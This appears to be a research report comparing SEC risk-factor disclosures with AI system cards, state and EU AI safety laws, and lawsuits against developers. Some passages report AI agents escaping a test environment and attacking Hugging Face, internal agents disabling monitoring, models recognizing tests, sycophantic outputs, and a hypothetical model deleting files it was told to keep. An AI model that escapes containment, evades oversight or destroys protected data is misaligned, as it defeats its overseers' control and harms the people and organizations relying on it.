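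These results suggest that fear of lawsuits best explains why companies add warnings, and that convenience best explains why the warnings sound alike. Old warnings probably survive because deleting them takes effort and neither judges nor SEC staff ask for it. Freewritings concluded in 2018 that companies would not change until the SEC's responses matched its guidance. Brown and colleagues' results suggest that the SEC would not have to write to every company, since a letter to an industry leader can also change what its competitors write. Such a letter would shorten the risk-factor section only if it asked for a deletion.

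## What happened when the SEC required risk factors and later tried to shorten them?

After the SEC required risk factors in annual reports in 2005, companies with little reason to fear lawsuits wrote more, and more clearly, about their risks. In 2020 the SEC tried to shorten the section, but at the largest companies it grew by more than a page. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins now wants to weaken the legal reasons for writing generic warnings. As of early December 2026, the agency appears not to have proposed a rule to do so.

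### Voluntary and compulsory warnings

For ten years after Congress created the safe harbor in 1995, most companies could choose whether to include risk factors in their annual reports. The main legal reason to include them was to protect forecasts, and that protection mattered more to companies that expected lawsuits. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) compared annual reports from 1996 to 2010 for companies with a high risk of facing a securities class action and companies with a low risk, judged before any suit.

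The researchers based their measures on what Congress, the courts and the SEC had said a meaningful warning should be:

| Standard | Example from the law | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Courts have refused to protect companies whose discussion of risks was "cursory" | Number of words |
| Up to date | In *Asher v. Baxter*, the company's warnings "remained fixed even as the risks changed" | Similarity to the previous year's text |
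| Readable | In a suit against Nike, the court ruled out warnings "too cryptic to be meaningful to the average investor" | Fog index |

The Fog index estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

A text with 30 words per sentence and 20% long words scores 0.4 × 50, or 20, which is university level.

While disclosure was voluntary, companies at high risk of being sued wrote more, revised their text more each year and used more readable language. After disclosure became mandatory in 2005, the low-risk companies moved closer to them on all three measures. The high-risk companies still wrote significantly more, and the amount they wrote continued to rise with that risk.

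The two groups' warnings also became more alike in how well they predicted risk. Nelson and Pritchard used much the same test as Campbell and colleagues, checking whether companies with unexpectedly long text had riskier shares over the following year. While disclosure was voluntary, the text was significantly more informative at high-risk companies than at low-risk ones. After 2005, the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that, for some companies, voluntary disclosure is no substitute for a requirement.

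The comparison is more convincing than a simple before-and-after study because many high-risk companies already had risk factors. The requirement changed less for them, so they serve as a rough control group. But the gap in how well the text predicted risk could have narrowed because the low-risk companies' warnings got better or because the high-risk companies' warnings got worse. The 2008 financial crisis fell in the middle of the compulsory period, and Beatty, Cheng and Zhang found that risk factors became less relevant after it, so some of the narrowing may reflect a decline in the high-risk companies' warnings.

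The measures are also debatable. Nelson and Pritchard counted longer sections as better, other things being equal, while the SEC came to see length as a problem. Their readability result seems to conflict with Marwaha's finding that companies wrote more complex risk factors where the makeup of the appeals court favored shareholders. Fear of lawsuits may have a more predictable effect on how much companies write than on how clearly they write.

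Nelson and Pritchard cite two older studies that illustrate other effects of disclosure requirements. In 2008 the SEC exempted companies worth less than $75 million from certain disclosures. Cheng and others found that shares became harder to trade even at companies that kept disclosing voluntarily, and more so at those that stopped. One interpretation is that investors value a commitment to keep disclosing, which a company cannot easily make on its own. But requirements can also drive companies away. Bushee and Leuz found that many companies moved to the less regulated Pink Sheets when the SEC's reporting rules reached the OTC Bulletin Board, a market for small stocks, in 1999.

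### Why required warnings could lead to more forecasts

Requiring risk factors may also have affected what companies were willing to predict. Congress created the safe harbor partly because it worried that lawsuits discouraged managers from talking about the future. The statute requires warnings to accompany a forecast, but Nelson and Pritchard explain that courts have interpreted "accompanied by" loosely, so risk factors already on file can protect later forecasts.

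Before 2005, a company with no risk factors on file had to write some before it could use this defense. Once the SEC required risk factors, the company already had the warnings, so it could make an extra forecast with less legal risk. Suppose the electric bicycle company had never published risk factors and had kept its sales forecasts private. After 2005, it has to disclose that it depends on one battery supplier. Its lawyers might then be more comfortable with a public forecast, because the warning is already on file.

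If companies did respond this way, forecasts should have increased most among those that had published no warnings before. High-risk companies that already had the legal protection would have had less reason to change. Investors could have benefited from the requirement without reading the risk factors, because they would have received forecasts that companies had previously withheld.

### What the SEC changed in 2020

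In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, a February 2026 speech, Atkins recalled supporting the rule that created Item 1A, the risk-factor section, when he was a commissioner. He said he and his colleagues had expected perhaps two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". By 2020, the section averaged about 12 pages at the largest companies.

A 2012 law had told the SEC to review Regulation S-K, and the agency spent several years collecting comments before it proposed changes in August 2019. The final version took effect on November 9, 2020. The SEC wanted to make filings more readable and to discourage repetition and immaterial information. It made four changes to Item 105:

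| Earlier rule | 2020 rule | The SEC's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Companies discuss the "most significant" risks | Companies discuss the "material" risks | Focusing on what reasonable investors consider important should reduce the length and the number of risks |
| Each risk has its own descriptive subheading | Companies must also group the risks under headings | Readers should find the section easier to use |
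| The rule discourages generic risks | The rule still discourages them, but any that remain go last, under "General Risk Factors" | Companies should explain how a risk affects them in particular, so that it doesn't belong there |
| No summary | A section of more than 15 pages needs a bulleted or numbered summary of at most two pages | A page limit should make companies think about which risks matter, since they can leave some out |

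*Many companies struggle to adopt spirit of amended SEC risk disclosure rules* (2021), by the accounting firm Deloitte and the University of Southern California (USC), quotes much of this reasoning. Deloitte and USC researchers have reviewed the results of the amendments each year.

Changing the standard from "most significant" to "material" was an odd way to shorten the list, because a company might have 40 risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, but only five or six can be the most significant. The SEC's reasoning makes sense if companies had been ignoring the old wording, which the rule did not define. But the new wording gave cautious lawyers a reason to keep a risk in the filing, because leaving it out could look like a judgment that it was immaterial, which shareholders could challenge in court.

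The rules on headings and generic risks rearrange the text without removing any of it. The summary requirement gives companies a reason to cut, but mainly those just over the 15-page limit. A company with 16 pages can avoid the summary by cutting one page, but a company with 40 would have to cut 25. Adding the summary is much easier than that, especially if the company's lawyers can copy the existing subheadings into a list.

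### What companies did

Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi, in *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier*, report the results for 434 companies in the S&P 500. The companies had each filed four annual reports under the new rule by April 2024:

| Annual report | Average pages | Average number of risk factors | Companies with a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last before the amendments | 12.2 | just under 31 | not required |
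| First year after | 13.3 | just over 31 | 22% |
| Second year | 13.6 | just under 31.4 | 23% |
| Third year | 13.6 | 31.5 | 24% |
| Fourth year | 13.7 | 31.5 | 24% |

The sections therefore grew by about 12% overall, with most of the increase in the first year. The number of risk factors hardly changed, so the average risk factor got longer. The summaries averaged about 1.5 pages. If the page counts exclude them, readers have slightly more to read than the table shows.

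The SEC had estimated that 40% of all companies would exceed the 15-page limit. Among the largest companies, the actual share was 19% in the first year and 21% in the second, according to Cooley PubCo, a law firm's blog. Some companies may have cut their text to stay below the limit, but the average beforehand was 12.2 pages, so many were never above it. The small rise in the second year also suggests that the limit put little pressure on companies.

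Most early summaries did not prioritize the risks. Among the first 88 S&P 500 companies to file under the new rule, Deloitte and USC found 15 with summaries. Twelve of these listed all or most of the risk-factor subheadings, often word for word. The other three did prioritize, and one mentioned fewer than half of the company's risks. The SEC had allowed companies to leave risks out of the summary, but a lawyer worried about a later suit has little reason to omit any.

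The headings were not much more useful. Companies used five on average, with names such as "business" and "operations". In the fourth year, 80 companies put at least 20 risk factors under a single heading, and one heading covered 54.

About a third of companies used the "General Risk Factors" heading each year, with just under five risk factors under it on average. Kingsley and colleagues correctly treat this as contrary to the SEC's advice, but the companies were also following the rule, because generic risks are supposed to go under that heading. The share of companies using the heading is a poor measure of boilerplate, since a company without it may have removed its generic risks or left them among the others. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid the heading. A company that puts a warning there practically concedes that the warning would fit any company, and may then have trouble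 convincing a judge that it was meaningful.

### A study of the wording

Page counts do not show whether the text became easier to read. *A Content Analysis of the Modernization of Regulation S-K* (Swift and Colon, 2024) used software to compare the wording of annual reports from two years before the amendments and two years after. It covered 300 reports from 75 of the large companies in the S&P 100 index.

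Risk-factor sections were longer after the amendments and contained more negative words, but their use of positive and uncertain words did not change significantly. Readability did not improve. The median Fog score over the whole period was about 20, and the estimated change was toward harder text, though only borderline significant.

The size of these effects is hard to interpret because Swift and Colon used the features of a report to predict whether it came from before or after the amendments, rather than estimating how many words the amendments added. Their estimate of 0.18 for length means that a section about 2.7 times as long as another, and otherwise similar, was 18 percentage points more likely to come from the later period, not that sections grew by 18%.

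When the researchers read the documents, they found that many companies had trimmed the section to just under 15 pages. Atkins agrees that some companies may have done this, but says that many more kept their long sections and added a summary. Both could be true even though the average length rose, if fewer companies trimmed a page or two than kept adding text. Companies can also easily meet a page limit by using smaller type or narrower margins, so a shorter section does not necessarily contain fewer words.

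### The pandemic, climate change and AI

Neither project had a control group of companies unaffected by the amendments. A typical large company filed its last report under the old rule by February 2020 and its first under the new one in early 2021, and Covid-19 spread around the world in between. A before-and-after comparison therefore counts whatever companies added because of the pandemic as an effect of the rule.

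Deloitte and USC tried to separate the two in the first 88 filings. All but one of the companies had a risk factor devoted to Covid-19, ranging from a fifth of a page to five pages. Seven companies also mentioned the pandemic in at least 12 other risk factors. Even without the pandemic text, the average number of pages and risks had not fallen. This is fairly good evidence that the amendments did not produce the cuts the SEC wanted, at least in the first few months.

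The average risk-factor section never got shorter, even though the pandemic text should have become less necessary with time. Covid-19 was still one of the most common topics under "General Risk Factors" in the fourth year, according to Kingsley and colleagues. Some companies had apparently moved the warning to the end of the section instead of deleting it.

Climate change probably explains much of the increase in the number of risk factors in the second year. Cooley PubCo reports that about 150 of 439 companies added at least one new risk factor on the subject. Of these, 16 added two and 2 added three, for a total of roughly 170, or 0.4 per company. The average number of risk factors rose by about the same amount that year. Over 75% of the companies that discussed the shift to a low-carbon economy warned that they might miss their sustainability goals or disappoint regulators, investors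 or customers. Such a warning may be true, but it is also a useful defense for a company that has published ambitious goals.

AI explains much less of the growth. By the fourth year, 273 of the 434 companies mentioned AI in at least one risk factor, but only a little over 15% had a risk factor devoted to it. The average section grew by 0.1 pages that year, and the number of risk factors did not change. Most companies seem to have added AI to warnings they already had. The most common addition was a warning that hackers could use AI, which is a danger to almost any company with a computer network. White & Case's figure for 2023 was lower, at 12%, but such counts depend on the dates and on what qualifies as an AI risk.

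The SEC also contributed to the growth. In April 2020, its chairman and the head of the division that reviews filings urged companies to provide "as much information as is practicable" about the pandemic. In March 2022, the agency proposed requiring companies to disclose climate risks. A lawyer could reasonably conclude that the SEC wanted companies to shorten their risk factors in general but write more about current events.

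The amendments may still have slowed the growth. After the first year, the average section grew by only about 1% a year, compared with the roughly 8% a year that Hope and colleagues found from 2006 to 2011. But the earlier study counted words at a much wider range of companies, and growth may already have slowed before 2020. A better test would compare companies whose sections were just over 15 pages in 2019 with those just under. The pandemic affected both groups, but only the companies over 15 pages had to cut text or write a summary. If the limit worked, their sections should have shrunk relative to the others.

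### Atkins's diagnosis

In his February 2026 speech, Atkins called risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers", but he did not blame the wording of Item 105. He asked whether the section mainly exists to tell investors what worries managers or to help companies defend themselves in court, and he offered one remedy for each answer.

If risk factors are mainly meant to inform investors, the SEC or the company itself could publish a separate list of risks that apply to most companies in most industries, such as new laws, geopolitical conflict and natural disasters. Atkins compared this list to the general terms and conditions of a contract. A company would refer to the list in its annual report, add to it where necessary, and use Item 1A for its own risks.

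The electric bicycle company could then delete its paragraphs on recessions and storms and keep the one on its battery supplier. But the list might not shorten the section much. Companies that use the "General Risk Factors" heading put about five risk factors under it, while the average for all companies is 31.5 risk factors in total. Deleting five would remove about a sixth, although companies probably have other generic warnings elsewhere in the section.

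Lawyers might also hesitate to rely on the list because its contents would be boilerplate by design, and courts say that boilerplate does not protect a forecast. In principle, a company's own generic warnings should not protect it either, so it would lose little by replacing them. But Cazier and colleagues found that judges were less likely to fault long and standardized text, which gives lawyers some reason to keep the old warnings. The SEC could reduce this worry by stating how referring to the list would affect the safe harbor, although judges would still have to apply the statute.

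If risk factors mainly serve as a legal defense, Atkins would give companies a new safe harbor for omitting generic risks. Failing to disclose the effects of a publicized event that is reasonably likely to affect most companies would not count as a material omission under some or all of the antifraud rules. Companies would no longer need to list every possible disaster in case shareholders later complained that one was missing.

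This safe harbor for omissions addresses companies' fear of being sued for silence, but the Supreme Court had already limited that danger in *Macquarie*. Companies also write warnings to protect their forecasts from lawsuits, and the safe harbor for omissions would not replace that protection. The bicycle company could safely leave out a warning about recessions, but if a recession then caused it to miss its sales forecast, it could not cite the deleted warning in its defense and would have to rely on the existing safe harbor's other conditions.

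The boundary of the new safe harbor would also be hard to draw. If the United States put a tariff on all imports, the bicycle company could argue that it need not discuss the tariff because it is public and affects most companies. But a company that buys every battery abroad is far more exposed than one that buys its parts at home, and investors would want to know the difference. Neither remedy would do much about suits like those against Facebook and Funko, which concerned problems inside the companies that the public did not fully know about.

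### What companies and investors told the SEC

The SEC had opened a wider review of Regulation S-K in January 2026. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) asked for comments by April 13 on how to obtain material information without compelling companies to disclose immaterial information. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026) describes the comments about risk factors.

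Companies and their lawyers largely agreed that they write too much because they fear lawsuits. Eric Juergens, a partner at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, compared risk factors to "a free insurance policy". The US Chamber of Commerce supported a safe harbor for events that would affect most companies. Two other proposals went further:

- Nasdaq, the stock exchange company, wanted Regulation S-K to state that risk factors are only about the future. This would weaken the argument that shareholders used against Facebook and Funko in the Ninth Circuit.
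- The law firm Jones Day wanted the SEC to treat forward-looking risk factors as management's opinion, much as Michael Kahn had urged courts to do. The protection would extend to the decision to leave a risk out.

These proposals would affect more than generic warnings. Nasdaq's change would make outdated warnings less dangerous for companies, which might encourage them to write shorter sections but would also give them less incentive to update warnings after something had gone wrong.

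Several investors opposed new safe harbors. The New York City Comptroller's Office wrote that "liability drives reliability" and argued that concealment leads to lawsuits and full disclosure prevents them. Etica Funds, an investment manager, said it would trust the system much less without adequate assurance that disclosures were accurate.

The evidence on the 2005 requirement supports part of this argument. Companies at greater risk of lawsuits wrote more, and in the voluntary period their warnings were more informative. But the Comptroller's argument applies to useless disclosure as well as useful disclosure. The fear of lawsuits that leads a company to describe its supplier can also lead it to add a page about earthquakes.

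The two sides were closer on boilerplate. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, agreed that generic language written out of fear of lawsuits does not help investors, but it opposed replacing companies' own disclosures with a general list of risks. Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, made a similar point about risks that many companies share, such as wars and natural disasters. It wants to know how exposed each company is and what the company plans to do. On this view, companies should make generic warnings specific, and a shared list could remove the warnings without adding the missing details.

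Businesses also suggested more practical changes. The packaging manufacturer Greif wanted companies to focus on risks unique to them. Others on the company side proposed limiting the number of pages, using more cross-references, ending the compulsory summary, and letting companies disclose some risks on their websites. The Massachusetts state pension manager, MassPRIM, objected that investors would find it harder to gather all the information if companies spread it over several places.

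Of these ideas, only the page limit would directly control length. It would force companies to choose among risks, which the 2020 summary mostly failed to do. But a company that left out a material risk to save space could be sued over the omission, so a workable limit would probably need some protection for reasonable choices. Jasmine Wang, who teaches commerce at the University of Virginia, told Bloomberg Government that changes to disclosure and litigation "have to basically go hand-in-hand". Experience since 2020 is consistent with that view, since the SEC changed the disclosure rule but left the reasons for defensive writing in place.

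### The proposals in December 2026

By July the SEC had received more than 100 comment letters on Regulation S-K. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, Atkins (2026) said that a "materiality overlay" suggested by several law firms might help. It would let companies omit any required information that is not material. The overlay would probably make little difference to risk factors, because Item 105 has been limited to material risks since 2020 and risk-factor sections did not get shorter.

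Atkins also seemed less confident that rules alone could solve the problem. He had heard that companies hesitate to remove old disclosures and add others only because a competitor has them, and he warned of a "disclosure death spiral". He said the SEC could make it easier for companies to write less but could not force them to do so. He told his audience, an association of corporate governance professionals, that the final responsibility was theirs.

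The SEC planned to propose changes to its disclosure rules in October 2026, according to Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026). Such agendas are not binding, as Cleary Gottlieb (2026) notes, and proposals often move faster or slower than planned. Ho (2026) reported in *SEC nears proposal to scale back executive compensation disclosures* that, in early September, the White House had not yet received a draft of the wider Regulation S-K proposal for review.

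The SEC proposed the part on executive pay first, on November 13. It would concentrate pay disclosures on the chief executive and chief financial officer and simplify the required tables. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) would amend six items of Regulation S-K, but not Item 105. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) says companies may keep some of the pay disclosures after the SEC stops requiring them, because investors and their advisers may still ask for them.

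For risk factors, the shared list and the safe harbor for omissions still appear to be only ideas from a speech. Companies must still follow the 2020 version of Item 105 in the annual reports they file in early 2027. Even if the SEC published a proposal in December, it could not collect and consider comments and adopt a final rule in time for those reports.

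## What legal exposure do system cards and compliance reports create?

AI developers now face penalties for misleading safety claims and, in some places, for breaking their safety commitments. None of the main AI disclosure laws gives them a safe harbor for warning people. Government lawsuits so far rely mainly on older laws, and in one, California is using OpenAI's reports as evidence against the company.

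### Three disclosure laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the act's final text, closely follows California's law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has enacted a similar law.

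The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would sign the code, and told California that the code already contained requirements similar to many the state was considering.

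| | California | New York (from January 2027) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Safety framework; transparency report for each new model | Same | Summary of training data; under the code, summaries of safety documents where necessary |
| Confidential documents | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Same | Technical documentation; full framework and model reports under the code; incident reports |
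| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Same | Under the code, sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
| False or misleading statements covered | Material ones about catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the framework | Same | Information supplied to the European Commission on request |
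| Defense | The statement was in good faith and reasonable | Same | Fines require intent or negligence |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

In both states, a system card can serve as the transparency report. A large developer's card must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps the developer took under its framework. Neither state prescribes particular tests or requires the developer to publish full results. A developer that redacts information must describe what kind it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

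New York's wording leaves a little less room for boilerplate than California's. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles topics such as risk thresholds and outside testing, while a California framework must describe only how the developer "approaches" them. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also add reporting requirements. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York and 15 days in California, but both states require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

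In the EU, a developer that follows the code's safety chapter sends the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks before release, but publishes a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The false-information offense in the table covers answers to the Commission, so a misleading public system card would not violate that provision, though it might violate European consumer law.

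A $1 million state penalty is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer that counts as large, although neither state's law explains how to count violations when a company repeats a claim. An analysis from the California State Assembly lists amendments that cut the state's maximum penalty from $10 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU maximum would be $600 million, but the Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026.

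The laws may change. OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), but Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging a separate California law on training-data disclosure as unconstitutional (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*). A federal judge refused in March to suspend that law, and xAI has appealed. A win for xAI could encourage challenges to other disclosure laws.

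### False statements and broken commitments

The two states' bans on false statements extend beyond the required documents, so an executive's interview or a blog post could also violate them. Their good-faith defense applies only if the statement was reasonable as well as sincere. Neither state law mentions scienter, which shareholders have to prove in a securities-fraud suit. An executive who honestly but carelessly calls a model safe could therefore break the law.

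Neither law defines "material" or "misleading", so courts may borrow from securities or consumer law. If courts followed the Ninth Circuit's decisions on risk factors, a developer could face liability for warning that its model "could" evade monitoring when the model had already done so.

The ban on misleading statements about risk covers only catastrophic risk. Both states define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. A false claim about the quality of a chatbot's medical advice would usually fall outside the ban. A false claim that harmed only shareholders would too, because neither law counts lost share value as property damage.

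A large developer also faces a penalty if it fails to follow its own framework. Item 105 has no equivalent, since it requires a company to describe its risks, not to carry out a plan for managing them. But the developer writes the framework, so it can make its commitments vague, which makes them harder to break. It can also change an inconvenient commitment as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

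In February 2026, California received an early complaint of this kind from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it had complied. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53.

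### Consumer-protection suits

On November 16, 2026, the California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the state, hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

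The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. It says OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own disclosures to show danger. In October, OpenAI reported that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It later published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta cites both. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that every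 major AI lab has identified the same challenge, and pointed to the company's detailed technical and independent reports as part of an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it.

The older laws have practical advantages for California. The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits, but SB 53 provides only a civil penalty for these violations. The attack also might not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, because most categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. SB 53 also leaves remedies under other laws intact, so complying with it does not protect a developer from this kind of suit.

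Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, over harm that it blames on ChatGPT. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists ten counts:

- four of deceptive and unfair trade practices
- two of negligence
- two of violating product liability laws
- one of fraudulent misrepresentation
- one of public nuisance

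Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). That is a hundredth of the SB 53 maximum, but a product with millions of users could produce many violations. In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT and of "knowing the danger". By mid-November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot, Boone reports. The courts have not yet decided whether these allegations are true.

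### When investors rely on a safety claim

A false statement in a system card could also lead to a securities-fraud suit, even though investors are not its main audience. If the developer's shares trade on a large market, courts can presume that investors relied on the statement, because the share price would have reflected it. Investors in a private developer would generally have to prove reliance themselves.

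The closest precedent is an investor lawsuit over a driverless car crash. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, and the full story came out only after California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permit. In March 2025, a federal court in Michigan let key claims in the investors' suit proceed. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, by Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), partners at the law firm Cooley, explains that the court compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and found that they differed enough to support allegations of both falsity and intent.

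AI developers' reports to state officials could also be used as evidence against the developers. SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests but does not mention lawsuits, so a court might order a developer to hand them over. SB 53 also requires large developers to share employees' anonymous safety concerns with officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone the employee has accused. An executive who had seen such a concern would find it harder to claim ignorance later.

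Specific statements were riskier for Cruise than vague ones. Its executives had called the cars both "fully driverless" and "Level 4". The court allowed legal claims over "Level 4" because an industry standard defines the term, but not over "fully driverless", which reasonable investors would take to mean only that the cars had no safety driver inside. Pao and colleagues advise AI companies to use plain, nontechnical language in public, and note that courts often treat general statements about safety as puffery, meaning too vague to rely on.

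Plaintiffs filed 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up from about 15 in 2024 and 7 in 2023, according to figures that Pao and colleagues cite. This category includes more than lawsuits over false safety claims.

### What a developer knew

People harmed by a model can also sue for negligence. They generally have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. A safety document can be evidence on each of these points, especially on what the developer could foresee.

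Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already carry some legal weight, because US courts can use them to decide what reasonable care requires. Following industry practice is not a complete defense. In 1932, a court found a tugboat unfit because it lacked a working radio. Most tugboats had none, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Copying another developer's safeguards would therefore give an AI company only limited protection from liability.

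Plaintiffs already use developers' own statements to argue that the developers knew their products were dangerous. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's later admission that its model GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". It alleges that OpenAI knew the product was dangerous and compressed months of safety testing into one week. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), seven earlier suits similarly claimed that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings.

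### One passage used by both sides

Suppose a developer releases a model that manages computer networks, with this passage in its system card:

> In 12 of 600 long test runs, the model deleted files we had told it to keep. Our monitoring stops most of these deletions, and we consider the remaining risk low.

Six months after a hospital buys the model, the model deletes the surgery schedule and its backups. The hospital postpones dozens of operations, and the delay seriously injures one patient. It then emerges that monitoring had stopped only 5 of the 12 deletions in the tests.

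| Who sues | How the passage helps the developer | How it hurts the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | The hospital had notice and could have kept separate backups | The developer had measured the problem and sold the model anyway |
| The patient | Hardly at all, since the patient never saw the card and could not have acted on it | The developer could foresee lost files |
| An investor | The developer disclosed the deletions before the investor bought shares | "Most" was false |
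| The state, under consumer-protection law | The developer told the public about the deletions | "Most" was false, and "low" may have been misleading |

The passage's first sentence, a warning, shows that the developer knew of the problem, but it also gives the developer its best argument against the hospital. The second sentence, a reassurance, creates most of the risk of a deception claim. SB 53 would probably not apply to either sentence, because one injured patient falls far short of its definition of a catastrophe. It could apply if the developer's framework had promised better monitoring.

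The test results could also help the patient prove negligence. Seven unstopped deletions in 600 runs is a rate of about 1.2%, so if customers make 60,000 long runs a year, the developer should expect about 700 deletions. At an average loss of $5,000 each, the losses would total $3.5 million. If requiring a person to approve each deletion would cost $500,000 a year and prevent 90% of those losses, or $3.15 million, a jury could easily conclude that a reasonable developer would have added that step.

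Leaving the passage out would not solve the developer's problem, because plaintiffs could still demand the test records once the case got past its early stages. The developer could no longer argue that the hospital had notice, and it might appear to have hidden the problem. Publication mainly helps plaintiffs at the start, when they need facts for their complaint but cannot yet see internal documents.

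A developer might reduce its legal exposure by never testing for a hazard, because it could then honestly say that it did not know about it. That defense is weak if a careful developer would have tested, but it is better than none. Liability for known hazards can therefore discourage testing more than it discourages disclosure.

### Does any rule reward a warning?

The 1995 safe harbor gives securities lawyers a good reason to add warnings, but the AI disclosure laws have no counterpart to it. The safe harbor itself would rarely protect a system card, because it covers forecasts and a card's main claims are about test results and existing safeguards. It also applies only to companies that were already reporting to the SEC when they made the statement, which excludes most private developers.

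A few rules do reward warnings indirectly. A caveat can keep a reassuring statement from being misleading. In product liability law, an adequate warning can defeat a claim that the maker failed to warn users, but it generally does not excuse a defect that the maker could reasonably have fixed. It is also a weak defense against claims by people who never received it, such as the victims of an AI-assisted biological attack, who would not have read the system card.

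Other rules reward careful work more than warnings. The states' good-faith defense favors a developer that can show a reasonable basis for its claim, such as test records. The European Commission considers commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation reduces liability for responsible developers. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good governance records can reduce a nuclear operator's exposure. The same may be true of AI, but so far developers' published records have been more visible in complaints against them.

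The law mainly punishes false assurances and broken commitments. A cautious securities lawyer has reason to add another warning, but a cautious lawyer reviewing a system card has more reason to soften a reassurance or make a commitment less precise. Some developers might say less. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a page on the forum LessWrong, includes the argument that the ban on misleading statements gives companies "an incentive" to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all.

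That argument is strongest for interviews, blog posts and the voluntary parts of a system card. Large developers cannot stay silent in the transparency report, because they have to summarize their risk assessments and the results, and they face a penalty if the report doesn't meet the requirements. But a summary can be short, and no California court has yet decided how little it can contain.

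## How informative are system cards and compliance reports?

The most thorough system cards and risk reports are much more specific than most risk factors, and some describe the developer's own failures. But researchers have mostly measured how much developers disclose, not what readers learn from it. The evaluator METR, which has seen confidential versions of Anthropic's risk reports, has twice agreed that a risk was low but found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's evidence. Exact test results can also mislead if the model recognized that it was being tested, a problem with no close equivalent in risk factors.

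### Scoring what developers disclose

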